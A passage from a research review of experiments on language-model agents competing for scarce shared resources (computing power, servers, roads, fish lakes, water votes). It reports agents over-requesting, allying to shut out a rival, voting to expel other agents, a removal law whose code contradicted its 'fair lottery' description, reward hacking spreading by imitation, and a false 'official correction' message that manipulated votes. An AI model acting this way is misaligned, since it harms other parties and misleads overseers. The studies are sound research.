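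If all five request 4 teraflops, each gets 4. If one requests 8 instead, the total rises to 24, and that agent gets 5.6 while the others drop to 2.8. If all five request 8, each gets 2. Within the allowed range, a larger request gets an agent more computing power whatever the others do. The race is thus a prisoner's dilemma, and an agent that asks for more than its share defects.

Huang and colleagues tried three sets of instructions. One put the quality of the agent's own work first, another put avoiding overload first, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. The agents wasted less capacity under the second and third, but none of the three eliminated overload. The agents received a report on allocations and losses after each round, yet some consistently refused to reduce their requests and left others to cut back.

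This refusal fits exploitation well when agents were instructed to put their own work first. Some overload remained when agents were instructed to put avoiding overload first, and that is harder to interpret. These agents could not negotiate directly, so they may have failed to settle who should cut back.

In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents exploited a rival without overloading the shared resource. Three agents, A, B and C, queued for a single graphics processor. Each needed 6 hours for the first stage of its job and 4 for the second, but they could afford only the first 20 hours, so at most two could finish. An agent that finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A moved C to the front after finishing its first stage, and it never moved B. C usually did the same for A.

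When the move was free, A and C tended to take all 20 cheap hours, and B could not finish. A gave "Creating an ally" as one of its reasons. In the original order, all three agents would have finished the first stage and none the second, so the alliance increased the number of completed jobs from zero to two. But it left B worse off, and the processor never had more than one job to run at a time.

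### Nine jobs and an idle server

Crowding is easiest to recognise when an agent would do better by leaving the crowd. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested recent models in such a case. Each of 16 agents had one job to complete before a deadline and could send it to server A, send it to server B, or wait. Server A was down at first, then came back with room for six jobs a round, but a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. Server B always had room for two.

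The researchers scripted the first three rounds so that every group had the same starting point. After those rounds, server B had completed six jobs and server A one, which left nine agents with one last chance. The researchers then told all nine that server A had just completed a job.

The servers had room for only eight of the nine jobs, so one had to fail. But GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to server A. Six jobs succeeded, three failed, and server B went unused. An agent that cared only about its own job should have switched to server B, because it had a two-in-three chance of success at server A but would have been certain to succeed if it alone had switched.

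The prompt did not include the number of remaining agents, so the agents could not calculate these odds exactly. When the researchers added that number for Haiku and Luna, Haiku still always chose server A, and Luna's average choice did not change. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake, sending about two-thirds of its requests to the smaller server and completing only 4.9 jobs on average.

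Self-interest also fails to explain a traffic jam among 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). The agents chose between two identical roads, each with a travel time of 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of agents on it. Each day, a message named the road that had been less crowded and warned that many drivers might switch to it. About 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road, so the average trip took 95 minutes. Any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. The jam lasted all 100 rounds. When the message left out the warning, the average trip took 64 minutes.

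### Why copies of one model crowd

The nine agents in the server experiment had identical prompts. Copies of the same model that read the same prompt have the same probability of giving each answer, so their answers differ only by chance. If the prompt makes the model almost certain to choose server A, all nine copies will probably go there. An argument that convinces one copy will usually convince the rest.

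Choosing at random can spread the agents out, but only if the probability is right. If each of the nine chooses server A with probability 0.74, they complete 7.4 jobs on average, the highest average possible for identical agents choosing independently. Luna came close to this when a shorter version of the status report led it to choose server A 74% of the time.

Mori and Johnson describe the effect of similar reasoning with a formula. If N agents each ask with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions, the variance of total demand is

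Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With seven agents, a correlation of 0.5 between their decisions makes the variance of total demand four times as large as it would be with independent decisions. This does not always make overload more likely, although the researchers argue that it does. Suppose that seven agents share two places and each asks in two-sevenths of rounds. If they always make the same choice, they overload the service in 29% of rounds, slightly less than the 32% for independent agents. But a lower overload rate can come with worse service. If the service admits two agents at random during an overload, agents that always choose alike fill only 0.6 places per round on average, compared with 1.5 for independent agents.

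Ezaki and colleagues tested whether differences between prompts would spread out demand for the two servers. They added an unexplained random number to each agent's prompt. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, while in others each saw a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed in the last round, out of a possible eight.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
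|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol and Gemini used the numbers to spread out without being told to. In an earlier test, Sol always chose server A when its number was below 0.7 and chose server B about two-thirds of the time when the number was higher. Giving every agent the same number made Sol's results worse, because most of the group then sometimes chose the smaller server.

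Across all groups, Sol sent 160 of 216 requests to server A when the agents in a group shared a number and 158 when their numbers differed. With different numbers, its agents were no more restrained, but they stopped making the same choice at the same time. This is strong evidence that Sol's earlier failures came from crowding.

### Different problems need different remedies

Designers need to give agents different information, roles or turns to reduce crowding. When Ezaki and colleagues told agents with random numbers below 0.22 to use server B and the rest server A, Sol and Haiku obeyed exactly and completed 7.46 of eight jobs on average. The number of agents below 0.22 still varied by chance, whereas a scheduler that assigned each job to a server could complete all eight. Engineers already add random delays for a similar reason, so that computers do not all retry a failed request at once.

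More time can also help. When the nine agents had two rounds left instead of one, Haiku and Luna no longer lost any jobs to crowding, because jobs that failed in one round could succeed in the next.

A message or penalty that affects every agent equally may move the crowd elsewhere. When the researchers in the road experiment replaced the warning with the previous day's travel times, at least 96% of the agents chose the road that had been nearly empty in the previous round, and it jammed instead. Warning only some agents worked better. In groups of 20 that otherwise received travel times, warning five agents cut the average trip from 71 minutes to 65, whereas warning all 20 raised it to 95.

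Preventing exploitation requires changing the incentives. In the race for computing power, an agent always gains by requesting more, so giving agents different numbers would not remove the temptation. If the other four agents each request 4 teraflops, an agent gains about 1.6 by requesting 8. A fine larger than that gain would make the larger request unprofitable, and a limit of 4 teraflops per agent would rule it out.

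The graphics processor queue provides some evidence that such changes work. When Huang and colleagues charged agents $80 to move another agent forward, A and C's alliance was only temporary, because A had no reason to pay to help C once A's own job was finished. Fewer trials ended with an agent shut out.

### How to tell them apart

A researcher who sees an overload can look for several signs of its cause.

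| Test | Result that suggests crowding | Result that suggests exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate what one agent would get by backing off alone | More | Less |
| Give the agents turns or different roles | They follow them and the overload ends | Some break them when it pays |
| Let agents shut a rival out for their own gain | They leave the option unused | They use it |
| Give some agents all they need | They stop asking | They keep asking and leave others without |

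None of these tests is decisive alone. An agent may keep asking because it has misjudged its needs, as some did when they took power from the city grid they were forbidden to use. An agent that doesn't want to harm anyone may still lose by backing off, for example if it needs the place to survive.

Unequal results are weak evidence of exploitation. In another version of the road experiment, Ezaki and colleagues put five people on the roads with 15 agents that received the warning. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' averaged 80. The people had learned to take the road that the agents avoided, which also made the other road less crowded. Trips in groups made up only of agents averaged about 96 minutes, so the people gained without making the agents worse off.

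A model's stated reasons are weak evidence because they may not describe what determined its choice. A more informative test is to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. Huang and colleagues could assign each agent in their race a share of 4 teraflops without enforcing it. If the agents kept to their shares, the earlier overload probably occurred because they had failed to agree on who should cut back. If some still requested 8 teraflops, crowding would no longer be a good explanation.

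## How far do model, wording and imitation change the result?

Most experiments on scarcity use one prompt and a few models, often in groups of identical copies. If language model agents had a stable tendency to exploit under scarcity, it should persist when researchers change the model, reword the prompt or let agents imitate one another. Researchers have done each of these, mostly without changing supply, so their results show how far factors other than scarcity can move agents towards restraint or exploitation.

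### Do reasoning models free-ride?

In the shared-fund game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common fund, which the program multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. If all seven share one fund, each token contributed adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total but returns only 0.23 to the agent that gave it.

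Before contributing, each agent joins one of two groups, each with its own fund. In one group, members can spend up to 20 extra tokens rewarding or punishing one another. Each token buys a reward of 1 or a fine of 3. The prompt explains the rules but sets no goal, so a model has to assume one.

The last five rows of the table are reasoning models.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less | Joined the group with sanctions | Runs |
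|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 5 |

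Every reasoning model contributed less than every ordinary one. But only o1-mini and o1-preview free-rode most of the time, and o1-preview was run only once. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly kept contributing about half of its tokens. The reasoning models also all came from OpenAI.

Comparing o3-mini at three effort levels best isolates the effect of reasoning, because the model stays the same. Its average contribution rose with effort, contrary to what the paper's title, *Corrupted by Reasoning*, suggests. Free-riding was also more common at high effort, but the comparison is weak evidence because there was only one run at that level.

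The agents in that one run failed in another way. They earned 37 tokens each per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone, because their fines destroyed about 10.6 tokens per agent while their contributions added only about 7.5.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues then varied the payoffs and wording for the two most extreme models, with one run per variation. Llama-3.3-70B always contributed at least 86% of its tokens. o1-mini never contributed more than half, even when a new prompt described the game as a community project. Its share of very low contributions did fall with that prompt, from 69% to 46%. The difference between these two models is therefore fairly stable within this game.

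The researchers came close to testing scarcity when they varied how many tokens each agent received. o1-mini contributed 5.0 tokens when it had 10, 5.4 when it had 20 and 6.1 when it had 40. The amount hardly changed, much like the fixed requests of Grok's agents in the energy experiment. The share it contributed therefore fell from 50% to 15%, which makes it look most generous when it had the fewest tokens.

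### Newer reasoning models

Results from later models do not fit the claim that reasoning makes agents less cooperative. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) reports on models that played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. Each player earned 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the other player 2. Three older models without built-in reasoning cooperated in 43% to 57% of rounds, and three newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) did so in 52% to 57%.

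The newer models cooperated in 91% of rounds with a generous partner and in 18% with one that exploited them. They differed most from one another in the final round, when a selfish player no longer has a reason to cooperate. With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in the last round of all 90 games and GPT-5.2 defected in all 90. Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression.

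The older models also partly misunderstood the game. In a variant where cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does, they cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer models always cooperated. Some of the older models' apparent selfishness may therefore have been confusion.

These results do not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the newer models also differ in size, training data and safety training, as de Melo and colleagues point out. In the main runs, the researchers also asked only the newer models to explain every decision, and such a request can change behaviour.

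Reasoning models from different companies can behave very differently even when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), 39.3% of the private notes that o3 wrote before acting contained plans to withhold help or bargain with it, while none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's did. Models also differ under scarcity. When Rehm gave eight models extended reasoning on the fatal lake, the share of runs without starvation ranged from 0% to 60% across models, with five runs each.

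Models also rank differently from one game to the next, so "exploitative" describes GPT-4o's behaviour in a particular game better than it describes the model in general. GPT-4o never free-rode in the shared-fund game and preserved the GovSim lake in every run, but it cooperated least of the three older models in the prisoner's dilemma and was the most violent model in the starvation trials.

### A river basin in drought

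Wording can matter as much as the model. Groups of GPT-4-turbo agents sustained the lake in GovSim but depleted the pasture. Adding one sentence about overfishing to the prompt kept many groups from collapsing. Describing the scenario as a "game" may have made GPT-4o kill less often.

In *Framing the commons*, Ghadjari, Saidi and colleagues (2026) tested how wording affects a vote on water policy. Six agents represented farming businesses in a river basin with little water in the dry season. After four rounds of discussion, they chose a policy for the next 15 years. "Flexible use" let each business manage and trade water largely as it liked, while "restricted use" set tighter collective limits in dry periods. The researchers kept the basin and the land shares fixed and changed the agents' roles and what the moderator told them.

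| Framing | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Company experts, little guidance | 3 | Flexible use, unanimously each time |
| Company experts, warned about drought years | 2 | Flexible use, unanimously both times |
| Company experts, told about the tragedy of the commons | 1 | Flexible use |
| Landowners who care about the land's long-term future | 1 | Restricted use, unanimously |
| Landowners who want short-term returns | 1 | Flexible use, unanimously |

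The agents chose the weaker restriction in seven of eight runs, or in four of five framings when counted by framing. The warnings covered lower river flow, supply cuts, crop losses and higher pumping costs. The agents discussed these risks but proposed to handle them through trading, storage and different crops. When the moderator raised the tragedy of the commons, several replied that a market price would discourage waste.

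That reply is reasonable, since trading can reduce use if prices reflect scarcity. The vote is therefore weak evidence of exploitation, and no agent drew any water. The experiment also compares groups that heard different amounts about the shortage, rather than scarcity with plenty, because the basin was short of water in every run.

Only the long-term landowners voted for restrictions, and they did so in a single run. All eight runs used one family of models. The results of the other seven runs were so consistent that the change of role probably caused the different vote. But the role was close to an instruction, because an agent told to care about the basin's future has little reason to vote against protecting it. Designers can therefore change a group's choice more by changing what the agents value than by describing the drought in more detail.

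### Friends and enemies on the same lake

In GovSim itself, a few lines about how the fishers regard one another can determine whether the lake survives. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added a score to the prompt for each pair of fishers, from −1 for the most negative relationship to 1 for the most positive. Depending on the version, the score described the fishers' attitude to each other, their trust in what the other said, or the influence of the other's proposals. Every fisher saw all the scores and was told to take them into account in every decision.

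Three fishers form three pairs, which gives eight possible patterns of positive and negative relationship scores. Shen and colleagues ran every pattern five times for each kind of relationship and each of four models, a total of 480 runs. They combined survival, overuse, catches and equality into a score out of 100. Each figure in the table shows how many points higher groups scored in five runs with all relationships positive than in five runs with all relationships negative.

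| Model | Attitude | Trust | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81.4 | 80.7 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68.4 | 39.0 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.8 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 24.7 | 50.2 | −21.1 |

Ten of the twelve differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The exceptions are Qwen's results for attitude and influence. For GPT-4.1, changing the wording moved the score across most of its range, even though the fish, the rules and the number of fishers stayed the same.

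Hostile wording could lead an agent to overfish either to hurt its enemies or because it expects them to overfish and sees no point in leaving them fish. Shen and colleagues could separate these two reasons by privately telling one fisher that it dislikes the others, while the others believe that everyone is on good terms.

Describing the agents' relationships as positive did not reliably raise scores above those from the ordinary GovSim prompt, which doesn't mention relationships. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same with either prompt, Llama-3.3-70B often improved, and the other two models sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. Even describing every relationship as neutral, which looks like a harmless control, lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons among groups of three.

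Shen and colleagues did not vary the supply of fish, so it is unclear whether hostility does more damage when fish are scarce. But wording can move a score by 80 points, so if two experiments describe the agents differently, that difference could easily hide or imitate an effect of scarcity.

### One round of a copied game

In deployed systems, people choose which agents to use and may switch to ones that work well for others. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of such copying. It cites a real case in which programs collecting training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting sites that some went down.

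Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into code. In half of the prompts, the researchers requested a "Collective" strategy, using words such as "altruistic", and in the other half a "Selfish" one, using words such as "opportunistic". The models wrote 9,216 strategies for three games. Because the strategies are ordinary code, hundreds can play together without further calls to a model.

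In the common-pool game, n agents share a stock S with a capacity of k. In each of 20 rounds, a restrained agent takes S/(2n) and an intensive one takes twice as much. If c agents are restrained, the stock left after the harvest is

S′ = Sc/(2n),

and the next round starts with

S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/k),

or k if that is smaller. This is logistic growth with a regeneration rate of 2.

Suppose four agents share a full stock of 16 units. Restrained agents take 2 each and an intensive one takes 4. If one agent is intensive, the group takes 10 and leaves 6. The stock then grows by 2 × 6 × (1 − 6/16) = 7.5, so the next round starts with 13.5. The table gives the other cases.

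| Intensive agents | Total harvest | Left to regrow | Regrowth | Stock next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 14 | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that takes the double share once gains 2 units. If everyone is restrained afterwards, that agent loses about 0.7 units through smaller shares while the stock recovers over several rounds. In a group of 64 with the same stock per agent, it loses only about 0.03 units, because 63 others share the loss. An agent in a large group therefore has almost no selfish reason to hold back unless the others react.

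### How copying fills a population with exploiters

Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, the users' agents play in groups, and then each user compares results with a randomly chosen other user. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the user copies the other's model and attitude with probability

1/(1 + e^(−gap)),

where the gap is the other's payoff minus the user's own. Equal payoffs give a 50% chance of copying, and a lead of 0.1 raises it only to 52.5%.

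That small bias is enough for exploitation to spread through almost the whole population. Suppose 1% of users exploit the pool and always earn 0.1 more than the rest. When the two types meet, restrained users copy exploiters slightly more often than exploiters copy restrained users, so the number of exploiters grows by about 5% per generation at first. Exploiters make up half the population after just over 90 generations and 99% after about 185, well within the 2,000 generations that the simulation ran.

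This outcome can occur even if no user wants it. Exploiters spread as long as they earn more than restrained users at the same time, even if everyone's earnings fall as they do. Exploiters can also appear and spread in a population that starts with none, because the simulation occasionally changes a user's model or attitude at random, as people might when trying something new.

The next table shows the average result over the last 100 generations of 100 simulations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest. In the public goods game, agents contribute to a shared fund. In the collective risk game, at least half the group must contribute to avert a disaster.

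| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |

Small groups may do better because each agent bears more of the harm from its own overuse. This is simpler than the explanation from Willis and colleagues, who think some small groups consist entirely of Collective agents by luck, and others then copy their success. Their explanation also seems less likely because results barely changed when each agent played 16 games per generation instead of 4, which evens out such luck.

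The public goods game shows the same thing. The researchers kept the fund's multiplier at 2 for every group size, so the group's gain from full cooperation never shrank, but an agent's own return on each unit it contributed fell from 0.5 in a group of 4 to 0.03 in a group of 64.

The attitude in the prompt is only a rough guide to behaviour. In the common-pool game with groups of 4, users of Gemini made up 84% of the final population, split almost evenly between the Collective and Selfish attitudes. Gemini's Selfish strategies were restrained enough to sustain a small pool. In groups of 64, even its Collective strategies reached only half of the possible welfare when they played only each other, so large groups can fail without any copying.

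The stock per agent and the regrowth rule never changed, so these simulations do not show what copying does under scarcity. Slower regrowth would probably help exploiters spread, since restrained agents would have less to gain later from holding back. The agents also could not talk to, punish or recognise one another, and any of these abilities might protect restraint.

Agents can also copy one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Vaid did not vary scarcity, so the experiment shows how exploitation might spread but does not test whether a shortage causes it.

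### What a fair test would hold fixed

Researchers can attribute a change in behaviour to scarcity only if they keep the model, its reasoning effort, the prompt, the group size and the payoffs the same while they change the supply. They also need to fix how much of the past an agent sees. In a public goods game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-4-Scout always cooperated when it saw no past rounds, but only about 70% of the time when it saw 80 rounds. Llama-3.3-70B almost always cooperated in both cases.

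According to *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), cooperation increases when similar models interact. Testing a model only with copies of itself may therefore make it look more cooperative than it would be with different models, although identical copies are also more likely to crowd the same server.

Varying only scarcity shows what it does in one setting. To support a claim about language model agents in general, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with several models and several wordings and find an effect in the same direction in most of them. They would also need more runs than usual. If a group collapses in four of five runs under scarcity and in one of five under plenty, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in ten.

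All three models in the energy experiment over-extracted when need exceeded yield, though the experiment used only one prompt. The idea that scarcity makes agents turn to direct harm did not hold across models, since the direction of scarcity's effect in DECIDE-SIM varied from model to model.

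## Do rules still work when there is not enough for everyone?

Few experiments on rules for a shared resource also vary its supply. In September 2026, Rehm did so with GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of GovSim in which agents write and vote on their own laws.

### Laws written as short programs

Five agents, all copies of the same model, fish for up to twelve rounds. After each catch they talk, and each may propose one law, written as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, set the penalty for exceeding a limit, move fish between agents' savings and a common treasury, or remove agents from the group.

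Before the vote, the simulation runs each proposed law on a copy of the current game. If the law fails, for example because it would create fish from nothing, its author has two chances to repair it. Voters see a one-sentence summary and a list of what the law would change immediately. If a majority votes for the law, the simulation applies it every round until the agents amend or repeal it.

By default, the simulation enforces these laws by taking back everything an agent catches above its limit. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether agents adopt suitable rules, and much less whether they obey them.

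Each of Rehm's eight models played each lake five times with laws and five times without, for 40 runs per lake in each condition. Groups without laws could still talk.

### Three lakes and a need for 35 fish

The five agents need 7 fish each, or 35 a round, and a full lake can replace a catch of half its capacity. The table compares supply with need, assuming the group always harvests half of the lake's capacity and that capacity shrinks by up to 15 each round from the second round on.

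| Lake | Capacity | Final yield per round | Supply over 12 rounds | Need over 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 100 | 50 | 600 | 420 |
| Middle | Falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 | 420 | 420 |
| Fatal | Falls from 100 to 56 | 28 | 379.5 | 420 |

On the fatal lake, the group ends up about 40 fish short. If the five agents save every spare fish from the first rounds, they can all eat for six rounds, but from the seventh on, the lake can feed only four of them.

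Catch limits cannot close this gap. A limit of 5.6 fish each would keep the fatal lake full, but everyone would starve once their savings ran out. The simulation does not allow such a limit anyway, because it rejects any that would leave an agent with less than 7 fish, counting its savings. To sustain the lake, the group has to find food elsewhere or become smaller.

### What self-government changed

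Rehm counts a run as a success if it lasts all twelve rounds and nobody starves. Agents that the group removed by law do not count as starved, so a run that ends with one of its five agents left can be a success.

| Lake | Success without laws | Success with laws | Lasted 12 rounds without laws | Lasted 12 rounds with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 52.5% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 85.0% |
| Middle | 5.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
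| Fatal | 0.0% | 2.5% | 20.0% | 25.0% |

Laws appeared to help when fish were plentiful. With laws, 75.0% of groups succeeded, compared with 52.5% without them, but the evidence is weaker than this difference suggests. Each run with laws had a matching run without them. In 12 pairs only the group with laws succeeded, and in 3 pairs only the group without them did. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.5% of the time (p = .035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would look impressive by chance. Correcting for this raises p to .211.

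One model also accounts for much of the gain. Claude Haiku 4.5's groups went from no successes in five runs without laws to four with laws, and the net gain across all models was nine. Mistral Small 4's groups did worse with laws, falling from three successes to one.

Mistral Large 3 never succeeded on the plentiful lake, with or without laws, but overfishing was not the cause. Without laws, its groups never took more than the lake could replace, and the lake lasted twelve rounds every time. But these groups failed to share out the fish, and on average only 1.6 of the five agents were still alive at the end, though the lake could have fed seven.

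On the two poorer lakes, laws hardly changed the success rate, but they helped groups on the middle lake last about one round longer, 8.6 rounds instead of 7.4. On the fatal lake, an average of 0.45 agents were left after twelve rounds, with or without laws. Groups with laws overfished that lake in 58% of rounds, compared with 54% for groups without them.

### Removal laws that lost the vote

The agents often thought of the drastic solution. The table covers 2,171 valid proposals from all three lakes. The remaining 2.5% were of other kinds.

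| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Support for poorer members | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victims named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal under a condition not yet met | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Rehm concludes that the vote is the bottleneck, because agents propose laws that could save the group and then reject them. Some rejections were sensible, since about two-thirds of the proposals that named victims came from the plentiful and middle lakes, where the group could in principle keep everyone. But voters were just as unwilling on the fatal lake, where they passed 2 of 118 such proposals.

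The fatal lake could feed four agents, yet 91 of those 118 proposals would have removed two or more. A depleted lake feeds fewer, so some of the larger removals may have been necessary by the time they were proposed. These proposals were also very hard to pass, because the agents they would remove voted for them 6% of the time and the agents they would spare only 18% of the time.

Agents also turned against laws they had proposed themselves. Nearly all removal laws used a formula to choose whom to remove, so an agent could find out whom its own law would remove only from the test run. On the fatal lake, agents without extended reasoning voted for their own law 66% of the time when it would remove others, but 19% of the time when it would remove them.

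Only one of the 91 larger cuts passed. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent proposed to remove four of the five members, itself included, and three of those four voted in favour. That run was the only success on the fatal lake among the groups with ordinary majority voting, and it ended with a single agent. The law's description mentioned a fair lottery, but its code instead ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. They had all started together, so their order in the program's list probably decided who stayed.

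But the vote cannot be the whole problem. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano proposed no removals on the fatal lake, so their groups had nothing to vote down.

### Remove someone now, or perhaps later

Removal laws got more support when they would take effect only in a future crisis. Groups that pass such laws may differ from other groups in many ways, so Rehm took one law from a finished run and asked the eight models to vote on altered copies of it.

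The original law limits catches when the fish stock is low and then removes any agent that still cannot meet its needs. One version took effect immediately, and the ballot listed the agent it would remove. Another took effect only if the stock fell to 10 fish, so the ballot listed no immediate effects. For comparison, Rehm also wrote harmless versions that raised the struggling agent's catch limit instead of removing the agent.

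| When the law applies | Removes the agent | Helps the agent |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 8.3% approval | 60.1% approval |
| If the stock falls to 10 | 54.7% approval | 63.0% approval |

Voters noticed the removal in the delayed version. The summary mentioned it, and two-thirds of the voters who saw the summary referred to it in their stated reasons. When Rehm added a line naming the future victim, approval fell to 32.6%. In a follow-up that separated results by type of victim, adding the name cut approval by 39 percentage points when the victim was the voter and by 5.5 points when it was someone else. Self-interest therefore explains much of the effect of naming the victim.

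The delay itself had a large effect. With no name on the ballot, 15% of voters approved an immediate removal and 55% approved a delayed one. Rehm treats this as evidence that the form of a choice matters more than the agents' ethical beliefs. But the delayed law also differs in substance, because it may never remove anyone. In the actual games, groups that adopted such a law later removed a member in only 24 of 66 cases.

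The delayed law would also do almost nothing to save the group. At a stock of 10, the lake can replace only 5 fish a round, fewer than a single agent needs. The voters therefore accepted a version of the removal that would come too late.

A higher threshold can work. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5's agents passed a law to shrink the group as soon as the stock fell below 60% of capacity. The stock was still above that level when they voted. They removed a member the next round and finished the run without starvation.

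### What a short note can do

In another test, Rehm had the models vote on a law that would remove one named agent, and varied a note at the top of the prompt. Without a note, voters were more willing to accept their own removal when leaving would help. They accepted it in 4% of cases on the plentiful lake, 8% on the middle lake and 34% on the fatal one.

A note about duty to the community raised the figure for the fatal lake to 91%, while a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Both notes were short paragraphs, although Rehm describes this as the effect of a single sentence. The note about duty described accepting hard rules as a virtue and told agents that their sacrifice would "be rewarded at the end of the game through communal survival". The difference therefore shows how far a strongly worded prompt can move the vote, rather than how sensitive agents are to small changes in wording.

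The notes also showed a conflict between ordinary enforcement and scarcity too severe for every agent to survive. Half of the voters approved removing another agent when there was no note. This fell to 40% when a note explained that the removed agent would not survive, and to 22.5% when a note allowed removal only after a documented violation and a prior warning. Such safeguards resemble the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in successful communities. They protect members from arbitrary punishment, but they offer no way to choose who leaves the fatal lake, because there may be more agents than it can feed even if none has broken a rule.

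Weaker safeguards that let a group expel members in an emergency are also risky, because someone can gain by inventing an emergency. Rehm searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve a needless removal on the plentiful lake. The most effective one was written as an official correction and falsely claimed that the lake could not feed everyone and that the victim had agreed to go. Approval rose from 3 of 40 votes to 37 of 40.

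### Reasoning, a ruler or a treasury

Rehm also tried three changes on the fatal lake. In one version the models used extended reasoning. In another, a single agent could enact laws without a vote. In the third, the treasury started with 100 units, which the agents could distribute only by passing a law. The last column gives the average number of agents left in runs that lasted twelve rounds, calculated from the published averages.

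| Version of the fatal lake | Success | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Agents left in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 10 of 40 | 1.8 |
| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | 15 of 40 | 2.2 |
| Single ruler | 15.0% | 11 of 40 | 1.7 |
| Stocked treasury | 27.5% | 13 of 40 | 4.3 |

Extended reasoning and the treasury had the same success rate. However, all 11 successes with extended reasoning involved removing members, while 10 of the 11 successes with a treasury kept all five agents.

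Models that reasoned at length passed about 10.6 laws per run, compared with 3.7 otherwise. They approved 13% of proposals to remove a named agent and 56% of proposals to remove an agent if a future condition was met. Their groups also tended to end up with far fewer than the four agents the lake could have fed. Reasoning did not help every model. Qwen 3.5 Flash's groups lasted 2.8 rounds with it, compared with 10.4 without.

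When one agent ruled, no vote could block a law, and every removal law a ruler proposed took effect. But only 6 of 40 runs succeeded, all with Qwen 3.5 122B or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the improvement over majority voting could be due to chance. Three of the eight models never proposed a removal as ruler. Rulers also passed slightly fewer laws than voters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of concentrated power.

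The treasury could cover the shortfall for the whole run. With this money available, agents on the fatal lake proposed 49 removals, down from 147.

Even so, only three models succeeded with the treasury. Qwen 3.5 Flash did so in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 did so in three each. GPT-5.4 Nano's agents never produced a valid law. Mistral Small 4's agents passed a law to top up poor members' savings, but it did not subtract the payments from the treasury. The test run did not reveal the mistake because nobody was poor enough to be paid. The simulation later cancelled every payment due under the law.

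### People with small and large pools

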